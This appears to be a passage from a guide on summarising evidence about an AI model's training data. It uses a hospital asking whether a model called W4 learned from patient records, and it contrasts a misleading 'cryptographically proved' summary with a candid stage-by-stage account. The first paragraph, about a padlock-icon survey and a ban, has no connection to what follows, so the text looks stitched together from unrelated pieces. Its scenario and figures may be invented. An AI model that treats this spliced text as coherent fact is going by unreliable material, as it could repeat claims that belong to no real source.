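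A ban is difficult because, judging by the padlock survey, a company that drops its badge could lose customers to a rival that keeps one. Among people in the survey who saw no icon, 17 per cent of those who mentioned the missing padlock would have continued with their order, compared with 61 per cent of those who didn't mention it. The ban is therefore more likely to work if buyers make it a purchasing condition for every supplier.

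Whichever remedies the hospital chooses, it can easily test a draft summary by showing it to a dozen staff who haven't seen the record and asking them who checked the pretraining data. If several name the auditor or mention the proof, the summary needs rewriting before the hospital uses it.

### A bad summary and a good one

Every sentence in the following summary is true under the record with the split adapter run:

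> **W4: cryptographically proved training.** A zero-knowledge proof with a 128-bit security target backs the training of W4. Ten of its thirteen stages are proved, and twelve have evidence beyond the developer's word. No batch in a proved stage contained an example tagged as a patient record.

Most readers would probably conclude that W4 never learned from patient records. The summary omits the pretraining, and "the training of W4" could mean the whole lineage or only its last 0.001 per cent. The security figure is impressive but unrelated to what the data contained.

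A better summary starts with the hospital's question and puts the weakest relevant stage first, which for patient records is instruction tuning.

The evidence does not settle whether any training stage behind W4 used patient records. For instruction tuning (0.1% of compute), there is no evidence either way, because the hardware report identifies the dataset but not its contents. For pretraining (98.9%), Developer A says there were none, and nobody else has checked. For medical pretraining (1%), an auditor found none in a random sample of 3,000 documents out of about 200 million, so as many as 200,000 could remain. For adapter fine-tuning (0.001%), a proof shows that the training used no example tagged as a patient record, but the company chose the tags, and only its word supports their accuracy. Nobody has ruled out training that is missing from this record. The medical company could improve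 the evidence on instruction tuning by making a signed statement about the data, which an auditor could then check. The next review is in April 2027, or earlier if new evidence affects any stage.
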